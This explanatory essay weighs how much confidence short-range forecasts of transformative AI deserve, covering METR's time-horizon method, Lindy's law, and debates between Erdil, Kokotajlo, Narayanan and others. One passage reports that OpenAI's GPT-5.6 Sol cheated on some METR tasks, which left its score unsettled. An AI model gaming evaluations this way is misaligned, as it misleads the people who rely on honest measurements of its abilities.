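# How much confidence short-range forecasts of transformative AI deserve

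## What a short-range forecast of transformative AI claims

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate at which technology advances. Nobody has built it, and forecasters disagree widely about when it will arrive, though their predicted dates have been moving closer to the present. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the same shift in expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on the growth of computing power. Some forecasters they consider credible, including heads of leading AI companies, expect AI of roughly human ability within one to four years.

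A short-range forecast places transformative AI two or three years away. It is usually an extrapolation from measurements of what AI systems can do. How much confidence it deserves depends on exactly what the forecaster is predicting, and people often conflate three different claims.

### From a trend to a transformed world

The most modest claim is that a measured trend will continue. In March 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a paper on the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length was doubling every six to seven months, and METR extended the trend to project that AI would complete month-long tasks in 2030. Thomas Kwa, a co-author, wrote for METR in January 2026 that the doubling rate and the 2030 date are the most important numbers in the paper. Anyone can check such a claim by testing newer systems in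 the same way.

Forecasting that a named capability will arrive by a certain date is a bigger step. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027 (quoted in *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought). To get from a chart of software tasks to that forecast, the forecaster must assume that AI that improves at those tasks will gain the other skills too. The measure's meaning also becomes unclear for very long tasks. Kwa says METR cannot tell whether an AI that could handle three-year tasks could do a person's job for three years alone, or only with a manager's usual feedback, because none of METR's test tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

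The strongest claim is that AI will transform the world by a particular date. A forecaster who makes this claim must assume both that capable systems will exist and that people will use them widely and quickly enough to change how fast technology advances or who has a job. Sarma and colleagues treat capability, deployment and societal transformation as separate stages.

Each uncertain step lowers the probability of the whole forecast. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives 80% to the trend continuing for three years, 50% to the capability arriving if it does, and 50% to transformation following in the same period if the capability arrives. The probability of all three is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. The forecaster's total can be somewhat higher, since the capability might arrive by a route other than the trend. But someone who is 80% sure of transformation only because they are 80% sure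 of the trend has left out the other two probabilities.

### What the milestones mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Transformative AI is instead defined by what it does to the world, and forecasters use different thresholds. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were wrong, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

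AGI in particular has no precise threshold. Sarma and colleagues require only that it perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains, while other definitions require it to perform every task. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see it clearly and plan for it, but as they climb through thickening mist, they cannot agree on when they entered it. He notes that an article in *Nature* has already argued that today's best systems qualify as AGI, but he doubts that they do.

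Differences of definition can make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Amodei's forecast of 2026 or 2027 is about eighteen years earlier than that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the "full automation of remote work" is 2045. But Amodei was predicting when a system would be built, and Erdil when machines would do an entire class of jobs. If Anthropic built its system in 2027, and employers and regulators took until 2045 to let machines do the last remote job, events would fit both forecasts. Definitions probably do not explain the whole gap, however. A month later Amodei predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with profound economic effects, almost certainly by 2030, and it is hard to imagine people still doing remote work fifteen years after that. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that much disagreement remains when forecasters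 share the same definitions and information.

A survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite isolates the effect better, because both estimates come from one pool of respondents. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But deployment seems unlikely to account for the whole 69-year gap, since a machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job. Some of the gap may reflect the wording of the questions, since the same review reports that changing the framing but not the definition can move estimates by ten to fifteen years.

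### How METR computes a time horizon

Many short-range forecasts start from METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR explains the method on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at UC Berkeley, set out the method formally and reanalyse the data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

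METR begins with a collection of tasks, 228 in the version it used through the first half of 2026. The tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the answer as a success or a failure.

METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks, and times them. Each task typically gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needed an hour and another needed four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid human timing and uses a value supplied by an expert. The professionals start each task without knowing the project, as a new hire or a freelancer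 would, so someone who already knew it would be faster.

The AI then attempts the same tasks, with software tools but no human help, in six separate runs per task. The calculation uses only whether each run succeeded, not how long the AI took.

An AI tends to succeed on short tasks and fail on long ones, and METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero, to the decline in between. If *p* is the probability of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, METR's original version assumes

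log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

The fraction on the left is the odds of success. The number α represents the AI's general level, and β is how much the logarithm of the odds falls each time the human time doubles. METR finds the α and β that best match each AI's successes and failures.

The time horizon is the task length *t* at which this curve crosses 50%. The log-odds of success are zero there, so log₂ *t* = α/β and *t* = 2^(α/β). For example, an invented AI with α = 5 and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes. The same curve gives it a 73% chance of completing a 16-minute task and a 27% chance of completing a 64-minute one. Its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, since requiring higher reliability always shortens the horizon.

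The resulting figure measures the difficulty of tasks, not the time an AI spends on them. An AI that succeeds at a two-hour task usually finishes several times faster than a person. The odds of success also vary among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour figure does not mean a 50% chance on every two-hour task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A set of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task.

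### The series so far

OpenAI makes the GPT models in the table below, and Anthropic makes the Claude models. The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 are from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, by the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026). The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is from METR (2026), which gave it when introducing the 228-task version in January. The sixteen-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview is from *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a critique by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who stresses that it refers to 50% success on software tasks and that the figures on the 80% chart are much lower. The last column is simple arithmetic.

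| AI system | Date | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | released March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | released February 2025 | about 1 hour | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | released August 2025 | about 3 hours | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | released February 2026 | about 12 hours | 7.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | on METR's chart from May 2026 | 16 hours or more | 7.9 or more |

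On an ordinary chart, GPT-4's four minutes would lie almost on the zero line. METR's chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from eight hours to sixteen. The last column of the table in effect gives the height of each point on such a chart. Suppose the horizon starts at *H*₀ and doubles every *d* months. After *m* months it is *H*₀ × 2^(*m*/*d*). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ *H*₀ + *m*/*d*, which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/*d*. Exponential growth, with its constant doubling time, therefore looks straight. Superexponential growth, whose doubling time keeps shrinking, curves upward. A sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that approaches a ceiling, levels off. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR does not use release dates when it fits the horizons, so its method does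 not force the trend to be straight.

From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled seven and a half times in 35 months, or about once every 4.7 months, though the rate depends on which models and years are compared. The individual estimates are rough. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours, which would mean progress slowed after GPT-5, to 66 hours, which would mean it sped up sharply. METR's older set of tasks gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

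By May 2026, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's test set took people sixteen hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR warns that time-horizon estimates above sixteen hours are unreliable. In June, METR could not settle on an estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, about 71 hours if those runs were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

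On 20 November 2026, METR published a new measurement that covers much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news outlet The Information, reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. This figure is second-hand and comes from a different mix of tasks, but it is close to the earlier trend line, since going from 12 hours to 40 in seven months means one doubling about every four months. Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable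 Tasks* (2026), which cites *MIT Technology Review*.

### How to read a spread of dates

Careful forecasters give a timeline, which is a probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone is reached. Here is an invented example, made at the end of 2026 for some named capability.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 16% | 26% |
| 2029 | 13% | 39% |
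| 2030 | 11% | 50% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 15% | 85% |
| 2046–2055 | 5% | 90% |
| later or never | 10% | 100% |

The forecast's mode, the single most likely year, is 2028. Its median, the date with equal probability on either side, is the end of 2030. The 80% interval runs from the end of 2027 (the 10th percentile) to the end of 2055 (the 90th), leaving a one-in-five chance that the answer falls outside it. The forecast has no average date because it gives some probability to transformative AI never arriving.

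A forecaster who believes this table could truthfully say that 2028 is the most likely year, that there is a 39% chance within three years, or that the capability will probably take longer than three years. Listeners would think these statements came from people with different views. Real timelines have a similar shape. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, considers 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval ends after 2050, according to the Forethought essay.

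Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About 40% of the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 40% likely come true. One outcome is therefore weak evidence of calibration. If 2028 passes without the capability, that outcome had a 74% probability in the example forecaster's table. Judging calibration requires many forecasts whose dates have passed, and Sarma and colleagues report that the field lacks them.

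### Four positions

Informed people draw four different conclusions from the same chart. Some think that because the trend has held through several generations of AI, forecasters should presume it will continue until somebody gives a good reason to expect a break. Others think it will stop short of transformation because it will bend, or will continue in tests while real work lags far behind, as the technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A third group thinks the evidence cannot show whether transformative AI will arrive early or late, so the only defensible forecast is a wide range of dates. A fourth thinks any probabilities put on those dates are too unreliable to guide policy, however wide the range.

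## The case for expecting the trend to continue

In his May 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander defends the presumption that the trend will continue. He responds to a common objection to charts of AI progress: "All exponentials eventually become sigmoids." Alexander agrees that all growth eventually slows, as an epidemic does once most people have caught the disease, but this doesn't tell us when AI progress will slow. AI could become dangerous before then. Someone who doubts a two-year forecast therefore needs a reason to expect progress to slow within two years.

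### Forecasts of levelling off that failed

Alexander gives three examples of forecasters who predicted too early that a trend would level off. The International Energy Agency, in its annual *World Energy Outlook*, repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but each year solar deployment kept growing at about the same rate. The United Nations kept predicting that declines in countries' birth rates would flatten out, but the rates kept falling. A team at the Wharton business school fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons in early 2026, just before a new model overshot it.

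These cases show that experts can expect a trend to level off for years before it does. Alexander chose them because the forecasts failed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often such forecasts are wrong. That would require collecting forecasts of levelling off without knowing how they turned out, then counting the failures. The missed forecasts are also not all separate pieces of evidence, since an organisation that issues a new forecast every year can repeat one mistaken assumption many times.

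Some trends did level off, including the airspeed record, which Alexander himself cites. The record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets to ramjets, as engineers improved each type to its limits and then replaced it. It stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had the economic or regulatory will to develop anything faster than the ramjet. A forecaster who predicted a plateau at that point would have been right. Alexander thinks a smart engineer could have worked out the ramjet's top speed, and a smart economist could have seen that no country would pay for its successor. Both would have succeeded by studying the causes of the trend, and neither the slogan about sigmoids nor a list of failed forecasts can replace that study.

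### What Amodei and Anthropic expect

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei based his forecast of AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027 on two trends. Larger training runs produce smoothly better results across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. He guessed that the cost of a given result was falling about fourfold each year, and companies spend the savings on training better models.

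Every so often, developers also find something new to scale. From 2020 to 2023 they mainly scaled training on internet text. In 2024 they added reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers, to teach models to reason step by step. Amodei thought companies were so early in this work that raising spending on it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. If developers keep finding new methods, progress can continue even when the gains from one of them run out.

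"I don't know if it'll be 2027," he said at Davos, according to The Express Tribune's *AI may surpass humans in most tasks by 2027* (2025), though he did not expect it to take much longer. In the February statement that Forethought quotes, he qualified 2026 or 2027 with "possibly."

A year later, in an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote that continued exponential progress was "not certain" but had a decade-long track record. If it did continue, he wrote, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI surpasses people at essentially everything. The track record supports the expectation that progress will continue, but not the conclusion that AI would then surpass people within a few years.

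In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic made a narrower forecast. If the trend in task length holds, then before the end of 2026 AI could handle tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Anthropic put the doubling time at about four months, down from about seven. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026, so a four-month doubling time implies about 80 hours (two 40-hour weeks) at the start of 2027 and 540 hours (more than thirteen weeks) at the end. Even at the older seven-month rate, the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of 2027, so the forecast would still hold if the trend slowed considerably, though not if it stopped early.

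Anthropic concedes that the exponential trends it describes may turn out to be S-curves. It considers an imminent stall unlikely, partly because it has "not yet seen that curve bend". The absence of a bend is weaker evidence than it sounds, since the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential. Anthropic also sells AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

### Lindy's law

Amodei and Anthropic both make their forecasts conditional on the trend continuing. To estimate how likely that is, Alexander suggests that people who do not trust any model of what drives AI default to Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as much longer as it has already lasted.

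He illustrates it with two geysers. According to their signs, the first last erupted 100,000 years ago and the second ten minutes ago. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers should expect only the second to erupt within the hour.

To turn the rule into a probability, Alexander assumes that the lifetimes of trends follow a Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 1, the chance that a trend lasts longer than *T* years is proportional to 1/*T*, so a trend is half as likely to reach twenty years as ten. For a trend that has already lasted *t* years, the chance that it lasts at least *s* more is

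P(lasts *t* + *s* years, given that it has lasted *t*) = (1/(*t* + *s*)) ÷ (1/*t*) = *t*/(*t* + *s*)

The chance that it ends within those *s* years is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *s*). Alexander dates the trend from 2019, the usual start date of the "scaling era", in which companies have improved AI largely by training bigger models. That makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends is therefore 1 − 7/9, or 22%, within two more years, 30% within three, and 50% within seven.

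Seven more years is therefore the median. Alexander writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but a Pareto distribution with exponent 1 has no finite average, because very long lifetimes are too likely. An average of seven more years requires an exponent of 2, which raises the chance of the trend ending within two years to 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. Nothing in the data on AI favours one exponent over the other, and Alexander admits that he does not know what a Pareto distribution would mean for AI.

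### When did the trend begin?

The starting date matters even more. Alexander calls 2019 a somewhat arbitrary choice, and in another essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists landmarks that could serve just as well, including modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the neural-network design behind today's language models) in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Amodei dates OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely known reasoning model, to September 2024. The table shows the formula's result for each date, with exponent 1.

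| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance it ends within two years | Chance it ends within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 16% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 25% |
| Scaling era, 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 30% |
| Chatbots, 2022 | 4 years | 33% | 43% |
| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1 year 8 months | 55% | 64% |

The two-year figure ranges from 11% to 55% because people can disagree about what the trend is. Someone who counts from 2010 sees AI progress as one long process that absorbs new methods, while someone who counts from September 2024 thinks reasoning models began a new process with its own limits, as jet engines did for airspeed. The trend's age cannot show which view is right. Deciding between them requires knowing what drives AI progress, and Lindy's law was meant for cases where people do not know that.

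Alexander's landmarks offer some support for the longer view, since those from 2010 onwards came seven, five and two years apart. But he drew up the list knowing which ideas had worked. The airspeed record also rose through several generations of engine before a new generation failed to arrive.

His own statement of the law counts from the last time the trend changed shape. Anthropic reports a recent change, a drop in doubling time from seven months to four, which suggests starting the count later. Because a trend can change shape by speeding up, part of the 22% is the chance of faster progress, which would bring transformative AI sooner.

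### Can a trend's age predict its future?

Scholars have argued for decades about a rule that gives the same probabilities. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. The Wall would stand for another 24 years if a quarter of its life had passed, and for another two years and eight months if three quarters had. Gott therefore gave it a 50% chance of coming down between those two times, and it came down 20 years after his visit.

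He published the rule in *Nature* in 1993. If an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in a process's life, a process that has already lasted *t* years has a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of lasting at least *s* more, as in Alexander's calculation.

The physicist Carlton Caves objected that this reasoning works only for someone who does not know the process's age. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), he argued that a person who learns the age should start from their earlier beliefs about how long such things last, rule out every lifetime shorter than the present age, and rescale the remaining probabilities. The result matches Gott's rule only if those beliefs already had the 1/*T* form. That form is reasonable when the process has no identifiable time scale, such as a typical lifespan. When there is one, the rule gives absurd answers, such as a 50% chance that a woman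 on her 50th birthday will live past 100 and a one-in-three chance that she will live past 150.

Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and picked out the six older than ten. For each, he offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave every dog a 50% chance of reaching that age, so under it he could expect to gain $3,000 across the six bets. Gott declined, replying that he did not bet and that the rule applied to a dog picked at random from the whole group. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) reported that all six dogs had died and that Caves would have won every bet.

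Other philosophers side with Gott, at least where nothing else is known. Bradley Monton argued against him in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), written with Roush, but added a note in 2005 saying that he now thought Gott was mostly right in the absence of other information. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, he and Brian Kierland then defended the central idea that in many circumstances an older process probably has longer to run.

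Caves and Monton agree that Gott's rule may be the best guide available to someone who knows only how old a process is. Forecasters know more than that about AI. According to Alexander, people who study the causes of AI progress think companies can keep scaling at the current rate for another few years, mainly by building data centres. By Caves's standard, that time scale should replace the 1/*T* assumption. Alexander would not object, since he too thinks that understanding a process is the best way to predict it.

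The rule also uses no information specific to AI, so it gives the same 22% to any seven-year-old trend. In an online discussion titled *Greatest lower bound for AGI*, one participant similarly objected to using Gott's method to predict when AGI will arrive, because it would give about the same answer for any event that ends something begun in the last century.

Much of the dispute, however, concerns long lifetimes and matters less over two or three years. Gott's rule gave *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993, a 50% chance of publishing for another 123 years. Caves assumed a constant risk of closure with a time scale of 60 years and got 13%. For the AI trend, a constant risk with a time scale of seven years gives a 25% chance that the trend ends within two years, close to Alexander's 22%. For a short-range forecast, it matters more whether the risk is about to rise. Lindy's law assumes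 that the risk falls each year a process survives, but a dog's risk of dying increases with age. The risk to AI progress could also increase over time if progress depends on spending or electricity use that cannot keep growing at the same rate.

### What a sceptic must offer

Alexander's best reply to these objections is to ask sceptics for an alternative. Those who claim to understand what drives AI should present a model that covers such things as the growth of data centres and the speed of algorithmic progress. They should also explain where existing models go wrong, including the timeline model from the group behind *AI 2027*. Those who claim that nobody understands the process should explain why they would not default to Lindy's law.

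The second demand is easier to meet than Alexander suggests. A sceptic can get a 55% chance that the trend ends within two years by dating it from the first reasoning model, or 40% by keeping Alexander's start date and choosing an exponent of 2. But no reasonable start date makes an early end close to certain. Alexander's formula gives a 90% chance of an end within two years only if the trend is less than three months old, so anyone that confident needs a causal model of the trend.

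The formula also doesn't justify high confidence that the trend will continue. A trend must already be 38 years old for the formula to give it a 95% chance of lasting two more years. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow from 12 hours in February 2026 to 768 hours, or about nineteen 40-hour weeks, in February 2028, but the trend's age has no bearing on what such a system could do outside the tests.

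## The case that the trend will bend or stop short of transformation

Alexander asks sceptics to explain what drives AI progress and why it should slow down soon. Some of the best-known answers do not depend on fitting a sigmoid to the chart. Ege Erdil reasons from the difficulty of the tasks AI cannot yet do, and the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reason from how new technologies spread. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, thinks language models are a dead end. The others do not expect the current line of research to fail. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept every point on METR's chart and still expect slow change, and Erdil expects AI to automate all work eventually, though probably not by 2029.

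### What extrapolation leaves out

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, compares two ways of forecasting AI. Forecasters can extrapolate from the rate at which capabilities have been improving, or they can reason from first principles, considering how much computation the human brain performs, how much training data exists for a task, and how expensive it is to tell an AI whether it has done the task well. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but that first principles work much better for tasks it does very poorly or not at all.

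He points to forecasters who assumed that future AI would resemble the AI of their day. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that what computers could do depended on programmers' ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems that do many things nobody could write rules for. Later in the decade, when most AI systems were built to make predictions, other economists described AI as a source of cheap prediction, just before developers turned to systems that write and draw. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included neither programming nor mathematics.

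Erdil finds the same mistake in economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's inputs imply that language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and that automating 23% of those would be cost-effective. Costs would fall by about 15% on these automated tasks, which make up 4.6% of all tasks, for a gain of roughly 0.8% in Erdil's reconstruction. Erdil considers this a reasonable estimate for better versions of today's language models, but not for AI that gains abilities it now lacks.

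All these forecasters expected too little, and Erdil concludes that extrapolation will "dramatically underestimate" AI over the long run, so his essay is an odd source for a sceptic. He is also warning about forecasts that look more than a few years ahead. But his essay does point to a gap in short-range forecasts. METR's trend describes software tasks, many of which AI can already do. Anyone who uses that trend to predict when AI will automate all intellectual work is assuming that it will gain the skills it still lacks on the same schedule.

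### From the brain to a probability

To estimate when the missing skills will arrive, Erdil starts with the brain. Since the brain can do every cognitive task that people do, a machine with the following resources should be able to do them too:

1. enough computing power to run at about 10¹⁵ operations per second, a common estimate for the brain;
2. about 10²⁴ operations for training, because a 30-year-old has lived for about a billion (10⁹) seconds;
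3. as much training data as a person takes in over a lifetime;
4. a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, a limit set by the size of the human genome, which takes much less than 10⁴⁵ operations to find. That second limit comes from the most computation that physics would have allowed evolution to perform.

Developers already have the first three for most tasks. AI still falls short of people in many domains, so Erdil infers that its algorithms are worse than the brain's.

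Nobody knows how much computation it will take to find better algorithms. Developers had already used somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ operations, and Erdil assumes that the total needed is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between that amount and 10⁴⁵. He expects the cumulative total used to grow a thousandfold, or three orders of magnitude, by the end of the decade. If developers started from 10³⁰, they would cover three of the remaining fifteen orders and have a 20% chance of finding the algorithms. If they started from 10²⁶, they would cover three of nineteen, for a 16% chance. Erdil halves the 20% to allow for errors in the model, to get a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can use more computing power to make up for a worse algorithm.

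The even spread is an assumption made for lack of knowledge, much like Lindy's law, and the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If developers were sure to find the algorithms by 10³⁶ operations, the same calculation starting from 10³⁰ would give 50%. So Erdil's method gives good reason to take human-level AI by 2030 seriously, but it cannot show whether the chance is 10% or 40%.

Erdil is more definite about the order in which AI will master tasks. People have highly efficient algorithms for seeing and moving, which evolution had a very long time to refine, but not for scientific reasoning. He therefore expects AI to match people at science before it matches them at physical work. This could favour a short timeline, because AI research is largely scientific reasoning, and AI that learns to do it early could speed up progress on the other tasks.

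### Erdil against Kokotajlo

Erdil's main disagreement with Kokotajlo is now about that possibility. In their November 2026 discussion, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil, by then at Google DeepMind, described a "software-only singularity" in which AI improves AI research without more computing power or much new data from outside. Better AI would use the same resources more efficiently, which would lead to still better AI, until researchers got perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, summarizes Erdil's view as around 20% for an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, with a median of 2040 for full automation.

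Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion above 50%. He thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate their research in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate after that, probably by a lot.

Both men have moved towards earlier dates. Patel interviewed Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu as they were launching a new company, and the first chapter of the interview was called "AGI will take another 3 decades". According to Metacast's episode description for *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, the two expected AGI in 2045 or later and did not find an intelligence explosion plausible. One of the best-known sceptics of short timelines now gives it roughly a one-in-six chance.

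For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control robots doing simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. Both predictions are easy to check. His doubts about an explosion would prove wrong if AI companies made years of progress in a few months with the computers they already had. But the absence of an explosion by 2029 would not settle the argument. If Erdil gives an explosion by then a 20% chance and Kokotajlo gives it 50%, its absence would favour Erdil by only 1.6 to 1 (0.8 to 0.5), while an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1.

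Shortly before the discussion, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave Kokotajlo's side some evidence. After spending eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

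AI is probably already speeding up AI research, as Kokotajlo's forecast requires, but by much less than in Erdil's scenario, where research runs at twenty times the normal speed and makes ten years of progress in six months. METR found that compute did not grow faster than before, but it may still have grown. Nobody has yet observed how much AI can speed up research on a fixed supply of compute.

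The estimate is also fragile. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees guessed in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but that METR considered this very weak evidence. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it was not confident about that. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The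 assessment gives Kokotajlo's view some support, but a doubling at one company falls well short of showing that an explosion is likely by 2029.

### Capabilities, products and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor call their framework "AI as Normal Technology", a name that many people misunderstand. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of his July keynote, Narayanan (2026) explains that they compare AI to the industrial revolution and do not consider themselves sceptics about the technology. Their dispute with short-range forecasters is about speed. Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the path from research to economic change into four stages and give examples for language models.

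| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Language models |
| Products and applications | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation |

METR's time horizons belong to the first stage. Narayanan sees a big gap between models and products, since tests of a model do not measure whether a product built on it is useful. In the last stage, people and organisations change how they work to take advantage of the technology, which can take a very long time. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity did little for American productivity until about forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, partly because manufacturers had to redesign their factories around electric motors.

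Some of these delays would remain even if research went much faster. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra summarises one of Narayanan's reasons. Self-driving cars and travel-booking agents must run in the real world to encounter failures they can learn from. Collecting that experience takes time, and people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix the faults.

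Suppose a capability takes two years to develop, turning it into a product takes one more, early adoption takes three and adaptation takes ten, for a total of sixteen years. Doubling the speed of research would shorten the total by only one year. But a forecaster who watches only the first stage would see progress double in speed and could easily expect the transformation in half the time.

People have so far taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer or the internet, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. A summary of the report by the Product Impact Podcast says that generative AI reached 53% of the world's population within three years of ChatGPT's launch, and that 88% of organisations use AI. It puts AI's value to American consumers at $172 billion a year.

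These figures show that people have not ignored AI, but they show little about adaptation. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe can count as one user, the same as someone who has handed over half their job. The consumer value equals a little over half a percent of America's annual output of about $30 trillion, and much of it would not appear in output figures. Although half the world has tried AI, it is still far from doubling the rate of technological progress.

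Optimists and sceptics differ less than one might expect about why such wide use has changed so little. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, yet he agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He calls it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work. If missing abilities are the main obstacle, companies might adopt AI very quickly once it can learn a job as a new employee does, because they would have less to redesign around it. If the main obstacles are regulation, habit and the need for real-world testing, better models would help much less.

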